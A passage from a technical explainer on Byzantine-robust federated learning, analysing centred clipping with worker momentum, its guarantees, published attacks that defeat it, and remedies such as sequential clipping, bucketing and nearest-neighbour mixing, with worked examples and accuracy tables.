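| Client | Sends | Difference from $(1,0)$ | Length | Difference after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $(1, 0.2)$ | $(0, 0.2)$ | 0.2 | $(0, 0.2)$ |
| Honest | $(1, -0.2)$ | $(0, -0.2)$ | 0.2 | $(0, -0.2)$ |
| Honest | $(1.2, 0)$ | $(0.2, 0)$ | 0.2 | $(0.2, 0)$ |
| Honest | $(0.8, 0)$ | $(-0.2, 0)$ | 0.2 | $(-0.2, 0)$ |
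| Malicious | $(-9, 0)$ | $(-10, 0)$ | 10 | $(-1, 0)$ |

The clipped differences add up to $(-1,0)$. Dividing by five gives $(-0.2,0)$, so the new aggregate is $(0.8,0)$. The average of the honest updates is $(1,0)$. The plain mean of all five updates is $(-1,0)$, which would move the model backwards.

The malicious client would have had the same effect by sending $(0,0)$, which is exactly at distance 1, or $(-9{,}000{,}000,0)$. In general, a malicious client contributes nothing if it sends the reference point itself, and at most $\tau/n$ whatever it sends instead. If $k$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, together they can move the result of one pass by at most

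$$\frac{k\tau}{n}.$$

In the example this bound is 0.2, and the attacker achieved all of it. The bound needs no assumption about the attackers and holds even if they are the majority. But it covers only one pass, and the attackers can push again in the next. If the five clients send the same vectors in the next round, the server moves from $(0.8,0)$ to $(0.76,0)$, and over further rounds the aggregate settles at $(0.75,0)$. The honest clients pull it back harder the further it drifts, as long as they stay within $\tau$ of it. With a malicious fraction $\delta$, the drift stops at a distance of $\delta\tau/(1-\delta)$ from the honest average.

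The server can also make several passes within one round, each starting from the previous result. With the good reference point of the example, extra passes only let the attacker push again, and they also lead to $(0.75,0)$. Extra passes help when the reference point is bad. If the server started from $(-9,0)$, each honest client could pull the result by only 1 before the division by five, so one pass would move it from $-9$ to about $-8.2$. The malicious client would then pull back towards $(-9,0)$, so later passes would gain only about 0.6 each, and the server would need 15 passes in total to come within $\tau$ of the honest clients.

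Centred clipping resembles Peter Huber's estimator from statistics, which picks the point with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for each data point grows with the square of its distance up to a threshold and linearly beyond that. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes centred clipping as an approximation of this estimator, reached by taking small steps from a starting point. It also states that a very large radius $\tau$ turns the rule into a plain average, which one client can control, and that a $\tau$ close to zero returns the starting point and ignores every client.

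### Why the two parts need each other

The last aggregate is a sensible reference point because momentum changes slowly. From one round to the next, a client's momentum changes by

$$m_{i,t}-m_{i,t-1}=(1-\beta)(g_{i,t}-m_{i,t-1}),$$

so at $\beta=0.9$ only a tenth of it is new. If last round's aggregate was close to the honest average, it will still be fairly close to this round's. Raw gradients would jump about by their full noise in each round, and the server would need a larger radius to avoid clipping honest clients.

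Worker momentum also exempts the method from the lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms, which applies to centred clipping on raw gradients. Each client's momentum combines its gradients over time, so shuffling the gradients among clients would change what the server receives. In the two problems used to prove the bound, with 200 clients at a fixed point $x$, every client's momentum moves towards $x-0.2$ in the noisy problem, whereas the momentum of at least 152 clients stays at exactly $x$ in the attacked one.

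### What a robust aggregation rule has to achieve

Karimireddy and colleagues found that the median, Krum and similar rules can fail even when nobody attacks. Suppose an odd number of honest clients each send $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return $1$ or $-1$, however many clients there are. Skewed noise causes a smaller error of the same kind. For values with the density $3/x^4$ above 1, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and adding clients does not close the gap. Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that on some simple convex problems plain averaging converges to the minimum, while Krum, the median and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) do not.

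Their definition of a robust rule therefore asks for accuracy as well as safety. Suppose that a fraction $\delta$ of the vectors may be arbitrary and that the honest ones are independent, with $\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2\le\rho^2$ for any two of them. Let $\bar x$ be the honest average. A rule is *$(\delta_{\max},c)$-robust* if, for every $\delta\le\delta_{\max}$, its output $\hat x$ satisfies

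$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat x-\bar x\rVert^2\le c\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

With no malicious clients, the right side is 0 and the rule has to return the exact average, which Krum does not do. The rule must also be exact if all honest clients send the same vector. Otherwise, the bound allows the error to grow in proportion to $\delta$. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because a server can't distinguish rare but genuine values from planted ones.

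Under this definition, momentum helps any robust rule because it reduces $\rho^2$, the spread of what honest clients send, and the permitted error is proportional to $\rho^2$. With raw gradients $\rho^2$ is up to $2\sigma^2$, and with momentum it falls to about $2\sigma^2(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ in the long run. At $\beta=0.99$ the permitted error is about 200 times smaller.

### The guarantee for centred clipping

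For $\delta\le0.1$ and honest vectors drawn independently from the same distribution, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the result $v_l$ of $l$ passes from any starting point $v_0$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert v_l-\bar x\rVert^2\le(9.7\delta)^l\cdot3\,\mathbb{E}\lVert v_0-\bar x\rVert^2+4000\,\delta\rho^2 .$$

The first term is the error left over from a bad starting point. At $\delta=0.1$ each pass multiplies it by 0.97, so the server needs about 76 passes to reduce it tenfold. At $\delta=0.01$ one pass is enough. More passes do not reduce the second term.

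The constant of 4000 makes the bound very loose. At $\delta=0.1$, the second term allows a squared error of $400\rho^2$, or a distance of $20\rho$. A randomly chosen honest update has an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2/2$ from the honest average. The bound on centred clipping is better than this only if fewer than one client in 8,000 is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, so the theorem shows how the error scales with $\delta$ and $\rho$ but is of little use for predicting its size.

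The proof balances two kinds of damage. Malicious clients can move the result by up to $\delta\tau$, which contributes an error of $\delta^2\tau^2$, so a small radius is better against them. But a small radius also cuts into honest updates. If honest updates typically lie at distance $D$ from the reference point, the average amount that clipping removes from them is at most $D^2/\tau$, which contributes $D^4/\tau^2$. The two errors are equal when

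$$\tau^2=\frac{D^2}{\delta},$$

and each is then $\delta D^2$. The ideal radius grows as malicious clients become rarer, and it is infinite when there are none. At $\delta=0.1$, the radius in the proof is roughly ten times $\rho$, so the server would hardly ever clip an honest client.

This is also why one pass is enough from a good start. If the reference point is within about $\rho$ of the honest average, $D$ is a small multiple of $\rho$, and the proof gives an error of about $30\,\delta\rho^2$ after one pass. If the reference point starts ten times as far away and $\delta=0.1$, the theorem requires about 800 passes. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (2026) also makes the result conditional on a reference point near the honest mean and a matching radius.

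The proof differs from the algorithm used in practice in one respect. It requires a reference point that is statistically independent of the updates. Karimireddy and colleagues obtain one by splitting the clients at random, so that two thirds produce a starting point and the remaining third take part in one final pass. The researchers call the split a technicality and expect the algorithm to do equally well without it. The previous round's aggregate is not exactly independent of the updates, because the server computed it from that round's momenta, which are part of this round's.

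### How fast training converges

Karimireddy and colleagues then combine worker momentum with any rule that meets their definition. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the average squared length of the gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac1n+\delta\right)}.$$

This expression goes to zero as training continues, whereas under a memoryless rule an error proportional to $\delta\sigma^2$ can remain indefinitely. Without malicious clients, the expression becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, the usual rate for $n$ clients that share the work.

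The term $\delta$ limits how much adding clients helps. Since $1/n+\delta$ replaces $1/n$, a system with malicious clients learns as fast as an attack-free one with $1/(1/n+\delta)$ clients, again leaving out constants. This is about 8 clients for a system of 25 with 2 malicious, and about 12 for a system of 1,000 with 80 malicious. The constants matter, though, because the full bound multiplies $\delta$ by $c$, which is 4000 for centred clipping.

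The theorem rests on the following assumptions.

- All honest clients have IID data, and their gradients are correct on average, with independent noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$.
- The loss is bounded from below and smooth, which means that its gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as the model moves.
- The same clients are malicious in every round, and their share is at most the rule's $\delta_{\max}$, which is 0.1 for centred clipping.
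- Every client takes part in every round.
- The learning rate is low enough, and $1-\beta$ equals $8L$ times the learning rate, except in the first round, when clients send their raw gradient.

Karimireddy and colleagues allow the malicious clients to know everything that honest clients compute, and they assume only that the noise has bounded variance. In their proof for SafeguardSGD, Allen-Zhu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the size of the noise has a fixed limit, which rules out even normally distributed noise. However, they prove that training ends at a local minimum. Karimireddy and colleagues guarantee only a small gradient, which can also occur at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions.

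Under the theorem, the learning rate falls and $\beta$ approaches 1 as training gets longer or the number of malicious clients grows. Longer training allows more averaging, which leaves less noise to hide malicious updates.

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, later proved lower bounds showing that the main terms of this rate are the best possible for smooth losses. Karimireddy and colleagues give a variant with a faster rate, which also requires the gradients of individual batches to be smooth. Each client computes gradients at both the current and the previous model on the same batch, and uses the difference to correct its old momentum. The error then falls as $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$, but each client must compute two gradients per round. They did not test this variant in their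 experiments.

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies this pairing of worker momentum and a robust rule to Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each step.

### Choosing the radius, β and the number of passes

Karimireddy and colleagues set $\tau=100$ and make one pass, unless they state otherwise. The figure of 100 means little without the form of momentum that goes with it. Most software leaves out the factor $1-\beta$ and computes

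$$u_{i,t}=g_{i,t}+\beta\,u_{i,t-1},$$

which is $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long as $m_{i,t}$, so the equivalent radius is also $1/(1-\beta)$ times as large. Karimireddy and colleagues keep $\tau$ constant when clients send $u$ and multiply it by $1-\beta$ when they send $m$. A server that receives $m$ with $\beta=0.9$ would use $\tau=10$, and with $\beta=0.99$ it would use $\tau=1$. Changing from $m$ to $u$ also makes each step of the model $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long, so the learning rate has to change along with the radius.

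*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers on non-IID data, compares three ways of scaling the radius for $u$, with $\beta$ from 0 to 0.99. The table converts these and the earlier default to the equivalent radius for $m$.

| Radius for $u$ | Radius for $m$, $\beta=0$ | Radius for $m$, $\beta=0.9$ | Radius for $m$, $\beta=0.99$ |
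|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the earlier default) | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $10/\sqrt{1-\beta}$ | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| $10/(1-\beta)$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Training with an unscaled radius of 10 converged, but more slowly. Scaling by $1/(1-\beta)$ usually did better than scaling by $1/\sqrt{1-\beta}$, but failed at $\beta=0.99$ when malicious clients flipped labels. The follow-up recommends scaling by $1/(1-\beta)$ with $\beta=0.9$, which gives the same radius as the earlier default.

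The noise calculation partly explains this. The standard deviation of the noise in $m$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$, so a radius scaled to the noise should shrink roughly as $\sqrt{1-\beta}$, as in the third row. But the reference point also lags behind the honest average as the gradient changes, and that distance need not shrink when $\beta$ rises. A constant radius for $m$ leaves room for this lag. At $\beta=0.99$, however, the noise is about 14 times smaller than in raw gradients, so a constant radius gives malicious clients much more room relative to honest ones.

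No fixed clipping radius $\tau$ satisfies the definition of a robust rule. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a simple case in which all honest clients send 0, the server starts from 0, and the malicious clients send $\tau/2$. The server clips nothing, so the result is the plain average, $\delta\tau/2$, after any number of passes. Because the honest clients agree perfectly, a robust rule would have to return exactly 0. The theory avoids this problem by using a radius that shrinks with $\rho$, but the server would need to know $\rho$ and $\delta$ to choose it, and it knows neither. Experiments with a fixed $\tau$ therefore fall outside the 2021 guarantee, even when few clients are malicious.

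Researchers still use fixed values in practice. For example, *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) starts centred clipping from the previous aggregate and uses $\tau=10$ and three passes in its tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest and 5 malicious clients.

### The original experiments

Karimireddy and colleagues first showed that rules like the median can fail without an attack. They gave 16 clients MNIST images in which each digit class was half as common as the one before, so the two most common classes made up about 75% of the data. The test images had the same imbalance, and each client computed each gradient from a single image. Krum, the median and the geometric median reached about 75% accuracy because the model learned only the two most common classes. Most gradients in any round came from those classes, so these rules treated the rest as outliers.

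Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. The trimmed mean's success proves little, because by default it trimmed a share equal to the malicious fraction, which was zero here, so it was a plain average. With a radius of 100, centred clipping may also have been close to a plain average. That is the right behaviour when there are no attackers, but the test does not measure security.

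The main test used ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with 25 clients and IID data. Each client had batches of 32 images, which makes the gradients noisy and small shifts harder to detect. The test compared centred clipping with Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, at $\beta=0$, 0.9 and 0.99. The four attacks were "a little is enough", inner-product manipulation with $\varepsilon=0.1$, label flipping, and bit flipping, which here means sign flipping.

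The paper also gives conflicting numbers of attackers, 5 and 11, for this test, except under inner-product manipulation, where the main text and the appendix agree on 11. For "a little is enough" at least, 11 is probably right, because the appendix reports $z\approx1.06$, and its formula gives this value with 11 malicious clients but about 0.25 with 5. Both 5 and 11 of 25 clients exceed the 10% that the theorem allows.

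Momentum generally made every rule faster and more accurate, especially against the "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation attacks, and a higher $\beta$ made training more stable. Centred clipping performed best in almost every case, and under those two attacks its results came very close to those of training without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues ran each setting at least twice and again report the results only as curves.

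The comparison lacks an important baseline because it includes the plain average only with 14 honest clients and no attackers. The curves therefore cannot show how much clipping adds to momentum. None of the four attacks depends on very long updates, which clipping is best at stopping. At these settings, inner-product manipulation shrinks even a plain average by only about half. Centred clipping with a large radius may have done well partly because it averages nearly everything.

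Their test of the settings raises the same doubt about how much clipping contributes. Without momentum, they tried radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 with one, three and five passes, and the final accuracy was stable across all nine combinations. They therefore recommend one pass by default, but a ten-thousandfold change in the radius should affect accuracy if clipping contributes much. They also conclude that centred clipping can reach good accuracy without momentum, although in their own test of rules on raw gradients it lost a lot of accuracy under the "a little is enough" attack.

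A separate comparison with SafeguardSGD tested clipping against very large updates. Four of ten clients sent random vectors with a standard deviation of $10^8$, either in the first round or in round 2,000. SafeguardSGD uses one round's information to filter the next, so it applied these vectors once before removing the clients, and the model could not recover. Centred clipping with $\tau=100$ withstood the attack even without momentum. The four clients could still move the aggregate by up to 40 in a clipping pass, but a single unclipped vector would have moved it much further.

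## How centred clipping fails

Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for centred clipping assumes IID data, at most 10% malicious clients and a radius matched to the spread of honest updates. A server with real clients cannot be sure that any of these conditions holds. Even when they all hold, an attacker can work out where the reference point is and use it against the server.

### Updates placed around the last aggregate

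The subtle attacks in the original experiments, "a little is enough" and inner-product manipulation, build malicious updates from the honest clients' current average, while centred clipping measures each update's distance from the last aggregate. Özfatura and colleagues argue that much of centred clipping's good performance comes from this mismatch.

Suppose the last aggregate is $(0,0)$, the honest average is now $(3,0)$ and $\tau=1$. If a malicious client adds a harmful shift of $(0,1)$ to the honest average, it sends $(3,1)$. This is 3.16 from the last aggregate, so the server shortens it to $(0.95, 0.32)$. Less than a third of the shift remains, and the client mostly moves the aggregate in the honest clients' direction. If the client instead adds the shift to the last aggregate, it sends $(0,1)$. The server leaves this unchanged because its length is exactly 1, so the whole shift remains.

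Clipping depends only on how far an update is from the reference point, so any update within $\tau$ of that point passes unchanged, whatever its direction. The attacker can therefore choose the most harmful direction and keep to it. Momentum makes this easier because the aggregate changes slowly, so a direction the attacker defines relative to it also changes slowly, and the shifts add up.

The attacker can work out the reference point from two successive models and the learning rate, without seeing any honest update. Özfatura and colleagues usually let their attackers see the honest updates, but a version of their attack that used only the last aggregate cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 40.1% with $\beta=0.9$ and 57.0% with $\beta=0.99$.

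A server that also compared each update's direction with that of the last aggregate would not catch these updates, because the honest clients would look more suspicious. With $\tau=1$ and $\beta=0.9$, the last aggregate had an average cosine similarity of 0.07 with the honest average and 0.44 with the malicious update.

### A constant error in every round

The size of the damage is easy to work out if the honest updates stay fixed. Let $h$ be their average, and suppose they all lie within $\tau$ of the aggregate, so that the server never clips them. Each of the $k$ malicious clients sends the last aggregate plus $\tau u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction of length 1. With one clipping pass per round, the aggregate $v$ becomes

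$$v' = v+\frac{1}{n}\Big[(n-k)(h-v)+k\tau u\Big].$$

The aggregate stops moving when the two terms in the bracket cancel, which gives

$$v-h=\frac{k\tau}{n-k}\,u .$$

With 5 malicious clients out of 25, the error grows from $0.2\tau$ after one round to $0.24\tau$ after two and approaches $0.25\tau$, because each round starts from the poisoned result of the last. The distant update in the five-client example of clipping led to the same limit, but the server clipped that update, whereas here it doesn't clip any.

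The model then moves by this error times the learning rate in every round. With $\tau=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.025 per round, or 25 after 1,000 rounds. In real training, the honest gradients pull the model back as it moves away from the minimum of the loss, so with the loss $\mu x^2/2$ it stops where $\mu x=k\tau/(n-k)$.

The calculation fails if most clients are malicious. The error would then exceed $\tau$, so the server would clip the honest clients' updates too, and they could no longer stop the aggregate from drifting.

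### What the relocated attack did to accuracy

Özfatura and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious. The table gives accuracy for IID data. The last column is for the trimmed mean with the same worker momentum.

| Attack | Clipping, $\beta=0$ | Clipping, $\beta=0.9$ | Clipping, $\beta=0.99$ | Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated shift | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 65.9% |
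| "A little is enough" | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| Inner-product manipulation | 68.3% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Label flipping | 85.3% | 86.8% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| Sign flipping | 80.8% | 82.3% | 81.9% | 80.7% |

The radius was 1 throughout. At $\beta=0.99$, Karimireddy and colleagues' default of 100 is equivalent to this radius, so the attack succeeds against a recommended setting. Centred clipping with momentum does 17 points worse than the trimmed mean under the relocated attack, although it looks like the better choice in the lower four rows alone.

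To isolate the effect of location, Özfatura and colleagues also applied nearly the same shift around the honest average and around the last aggregate. With $\beta=0.9$, accuracy under centred clipping was 63.6% in the first case and 46.2% in the second. Under the trimmed mean it hardly changed, at 67.0% and 64.1%. Making the shifts 10 or 100 times as long made no difference under centred clipping, as expected, since it shortens them all to $\tau$.

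A few malicious clients are enough to make centred clipping fail. The next table lists the error from the calculation above alongside the accuracy that Özfatura and colleagues measured, again with 25 clients and $\tau=1$.

| Malicious clients | $k\tau/(n-k)$ | Accuracy, $\beta=0.9$ | Accuracy, $\beta=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.04\tau$ | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| 2 | $0.09\tau$ | 80.0% | 79.6% |
| 3 | $0.14\tau$ | 71.6% | 65.9% |
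| 5 | $0.25\tau$ | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| 7 | $0.39\tau$ | 34.0% | 45.8% |
| 10 | $0.67\tau$ | 33.5% | 32.1% |

For comparison, accuracy was about 87% when the only attacker was one client that flipped labels. Two malicious clients are 8% of the total, within the share that the 2021 guarantee covers, but they still lowered accuracy by about seven points.

The harm depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, centred clipping's accuracy was 19.2% under the relocated attack and 59.0% under "a little is enough", both with $\beta=0.99$. On MNIST its accuracy was 97.7%, even with non-IID data.

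### Clipping in groups

Özfatura and colleagues' remedy, *sequential centred clipping*, moves the reference point during the round so that attackers cannot tell where it will be when the server processes their updates.

1. The server ranks the clients by the cosine similarity of their momentum to the last aggregate and cuts the ranking into three clusters.
2. It builds groups of three by drawing one client at random from each cluster. With 25 clients this gives nine groups.
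3. It averages the first group's updates and clips that average around the last aggregate. The result is the reference point for the second group, and so on.
4. The reference point after the last group is the new aggregate.

The ranking spreads the attackers across groups. Malicious clients that all send the same vector are equally similar to the last aggregate, so they should fall into the same cluster, and each group should then contain at most one of them.

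Özfatura and colleagues' curves show that with $\beta=0.9$, which they recommend, accuracy came close to its attack-free level under every attack they tried, on both IID and non-IID data. A variant that clips twice reached the attack-free level under the relocated attack at every $\beta$, but did no better than ordinary clipping against the other attacks.

The paper acknowledges a weakness against clients that run "a little is enough". These clients place their updates near the honest average, whose similarity to the last aggregate varies a lot when gradients are noisy. The attackers can then fall into several clusters and end up together in one group, so the paper recommends keeping the momentum.

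The procedure also gives up the bound that makes ordinary clipping attractive. Under ordinary clipping, one malicious client among 25 can move the aggregate by at most $\tau/25$ in a pass. Here it can corrupt its group's average, which can then move the reference point by up to $\tau$. Five malicious clients in five different groups could move it by up to $5\tau$ in a round, compared with $0.2\tau$ under ordinary clipping, although the honest groups pull it back. A large radius makes this worse, because the reference point moves all the way to any group average within $\tau$ of it, and the aggregate can end up as the average of the last three clients alone. Özfatura and colleagues give no proof for the method, and none of the attacks they ran against it targets the grouping.

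### A small radius when clients' data differ

Karimireddy and colleagues found accuracy stable for clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but only on IID data without momentum. Özfatura and colleagues repeated the comparison with momentum for radii of 0.1 and 1, on IID data and on a non-IID split in which each client had its own random mix of classes. Training failed on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, a radius of 0.1 and strong momentum, even when all clients were honest.

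They report those attack-free runs as curves, but their figures for one label-flipping client among 25 should be close to the attack-free results, since one such client does little harm. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| $\beta$ | IID, $\tau=0.1$ | IID, $\tau=1$ | Non-IID, $\tau=0.1$ | Non-IID, $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 87.0% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| 0.9 | 82.2% | 87.8% | 75.4% | 86.2% |
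| 0.99 | 82.0% | 86.6% | 48.9% | 84.8% |

The first row is consistent with the 2021 finding, since the radius makes little difference without momentum. The problem appears when a small radius is combined with momentum and non-IID data.

Özfatura and colleagues suggest that momentum scales each new gradient down by $1-\beta$ and the small radius then slows the server further. The arithmetic supports this. If every client lies at distance $D$ from the reference point and $D$ is larger than $\tau$, one pass gives

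$$v'=v+\frac{\tau}{D}(\bar m-v),$$

where $\bar m$ is the clients' average. The server therefore covers only a fraction $\tau/D$ of the distance to the average in each round. With $D=5$ and $\tau=0.1$ that is 2%, which makes the aggregate about 50 rounds out of date. The momentum at $\beta=0.99$ is already about 100 rounds out of date, so the two delays add up and the model steers by gradients from long ago.

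With IID data, momentum also shrinks $D$. Momentum does not reduce differences that come from the clients' data, so with non-IID data $D$ stays large however high $\beta$ is.

A larger radius avoids the problem. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* reports a test with 20 honest clients and MNIST digits that occur at very unequal frequencies. Centred clipping reached 98.8% accuracy on both the IID and the non-IID split, the same as the plain average, while the median fell from 97.7% to 80.4%. But the error that attackers can cause is $k\tau/(n-k)$, which grows in proportion to the radius $\tau$, so increasing the radius to accommodate unusual honest clients also lets malicious clients cause more error.

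### Malicious clients that repeat one honest client

Non-IID data also strengthen the *mimic* attack, in which all malicious clients copy one honest client. The copies are genuine updates, so the server cannot recognise any of them as false. With 5 malicious clients out of 25, the copied client's data get 24% of the weight (six clients out of 25) instead of the 5% they would get among the 20 honest clients alone.

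A record of past updates doesn't help detect the copies either, since they are as consistent over time as the honest client's own updates, and FoolsGold would remove that client along with them.

The same study tested this on MNIST with 5 malicious clients out of 25. On IID data every rule kept at least 90% accuracy, because copying one client does little harm when all clients hold similar data. These are the figures for non-IID data.

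| Rule | Accuracy under the mimic attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 91.5% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 64.3% |
| Krum | 37.3% |

Krum does worst because it favours identical copies, so it tends to select that one client's update round after round. Centred clipping scores only about a point below the plain average because it uses every client's update, so the copies cannot displace the others. The mimic attack therefore harms competing rules much more than centred clipping. Researchers devised two preparatory steps to repair those rules, and both can also be applied before centred clipping.

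### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

In *bucketing*, the server randomly divides the clients into buckets of $s$ in each round, averages the updates in each bucket and applies the robust rule to the averages. The expected squared distance between two averages of honest updates is $s$ times smaller than between two individual honest updates. Copies of one client's update are also mixed with other clients' updates, and the mixture changes every round.

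With bucketing, one malicious client spoils its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can grow by a factor of up to $s$, the bucket size. A rule that withstands just under half of its inputs being bad therefore tolerates just under a quarter of clients being malicious with buckets of two. If 24 clients form 12 random pairs and five clients are malicious, the worst case, in which all five land in different pairs, happens about 60% of the time and makes 42% of the averages bad. The 2021 guarantee for centred clipping covers at most 10% bad inputs, so with buckets of two it covers at most 5% malicious clients.

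*Fixing by Mixing* argues that bucketing reduces the spread only on average over the random shuffles, and proposes a deterministic alternative called *nearest-neighbour mixing*. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates nearest to it, including the update itself, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients.

Suppose four honest clients send 0, 1, 2 and 3, a malicious one sends 100, and $f=1$. Each honest value's three nearest neighbours are the other honest values, so averaging it with them gives 1.5, the honest average. The malicious value becomes 26.5, and the median of the five new values is 1.5. If the malicious client sends 5 instead, that value is one of the three nearest neighbours of the honest 3, and both become 2.75. The median is still 1.5, while the median of the original values is 2.

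Mixing works in theory for any malicious share below one half, a limit that bucketing lowers. But the server has to know $f$ and compare every pair of clients, which centred clipping avoids. The benefit of mixing is also proven only for smaller malicious shares. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites the condition that mixing improves a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ when the malicious share $\delta$ is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is less than one ninth for every $\kappa$.

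Mixing did better than this in their experiments. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients and sorted half of the data by label before distributing it. Malicious clients sent the average honest update, reversed and enlarged. Without bucketing or mixing, most rules withstood at least six malicious clients. With bucketing they failed beyond four, as expected, since five malicious clients can spoil half of the ten pairs. With mixing they still had high accuracy at nine. However, mixing failed with six malicious clients when more than 80% of the data was sorted by label. Honest updates are then so far apart that a client's nearest neighbours are likely to include malicious ones.

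### An error that no rule removes

Neither step can fully solve the problem. Shi and colleagues prove that with non-IID data, every method leaves some error however long training lasts. This error grows with the share of malicious clients and with the differences between honest clients' gradients.

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter, $x$. Nine report the gradient $x$ in every round, and the tenth reports $x-5$. If the tenth is honest, the average gradient is $x-0.5$ and the model should end at 0.5. If it is malicious, the model should end at 0. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its final model is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

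Keeping a record for each client was enough to tell honest clients from attackers in the earlier example of rare gradients, but it is not enough here, because an honest client with unusual data sends its unusual value every time, just as an attacker would.

### Centred clipping as a Huber estimator

Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is equivalent to Huber's estimator, not just an approximation of it. Both look for the point $v$ that minimises $\sum_i\phi(\lVert x_i-v\rVert)$, where $x_i$ is client $i$'s update and $\phi$ is the *Huber loss*,

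$$\phi(r)=\begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } r\le\tau,\\ \tau r-\tau^2/2 & \text{if } r>\tau.\end{cases}$$

The gradient of this sum with respect to $v$ is

$$-\sum_i (x_i-v)\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\right),$$

which is minus the sum of the clipped differences. One pass of centred clipping is therefore one gradient step on the Huber loss with step size $1/n$, and repeated passes lead to its minimum. A server that makes one pass per round does not reach the minimum within the round, but it approaches the minimum over many rounds if the clients' updates change slowly.

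The equivalence allows Wang and colleagues to improve on the 2021 guarantee. They show that centred clipping has a *breakdown point* of 0.5, which means that it can withstand any malicious share below one half. Let $S$ be the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average $\bar x$. With the right radius, the squared error is at most $\kappa S$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{4\delta}{1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}},\qquad \tau^2=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(\lVert v-\bar x\rVert^2+S\right).$$

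At $\delta=0.1$ this gives $\kappa=1$, whereas the bound with the constant 4000 gives about 800 in the same units. The new bound worsens quickly as $\delta$ grows, reaching about 79 at $\delta=0.4$, where no rule can achieve a $\kappa$ below 2. The right radius also depends on the honest average and its spread, which the server can only estimate.

Wang and colleagues mainly argue that centred clipping leaves an error even under ideal conditions. Suppose the server starts at the honest average and every honest update is at distance $\sqrt S$ from it. The clipping radius $\tau$ is then larger than $\sqrt S$, so clipping doesn't change the honest updates. If the malicious clients all send distant vectors in the same direction, the server clips each to distance $\tau$ from that average, and after one pass the aggregate is off by $\delta\tau=\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)S}$. With 10% malicious clients,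 this error is 0.3 times an honest update's distance from the average.

Further passes make it settle at the error $k\tau/(n-k)$ from before, since a distant update that the server shortens to $\tau$ has the same effect as a relocated one. Writing $e$ for the error and using the radius above,

$$e^2=\frac{\delta^2\tau^2}{(1-\delta)^2}=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(e^2+S),\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^2=\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,S .$$

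This agrees with Wang and colleagues' general formula, which also covers malicious clients that pull in different directions and partly cancel each other out. It holds as long as no honest client is beyond the radius, a condition that limits $\delta$ to at most a third. The error grows with the malicious share and with the differences between honest clients, which $S$ measures once momentum has averaged out the noise.

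| Malicious share | Radius, in typical honest deviations | $\kappa$ in the guarantee | Squared error when attackers pull together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.0 | $0.13S$ |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4.0 | $0.33S$ |
| 30% | 1.5 | 14.4 | $0.75S$ |

The radii apply when the reference point is the honest average. The last column is more favourable to centred clipping than Wang and colleagues' account suggests. The factor $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ equals $f/(n-2f)$, the lower bound on any rule's robustness coefficient, so centred clipping does no worse here than any rule must do in its own worst case. But it also makes this error when the error is avoidable, because malicious updates that are extremely far away still pull with full strength $\tau$.

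The breakdown point of one half also assumes a fixed cap on how much honest gradients differ, but in many problems the differences grow with the gradient itself. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that if the squared differences can grow by $B^2$ times the squared length of the average gradient, the largest share of malicious clients that any rule can tolerate falls from $1/2$ to $1/(2+B^2)$. That is a third for $B=1$ and a sixth for $B=2$. For linear regression, the paper shows that the term corresponding to $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to the number of fresh examples each client uses per round, so clients with enough data can restore a limit near one half.

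### Dropping distant updates

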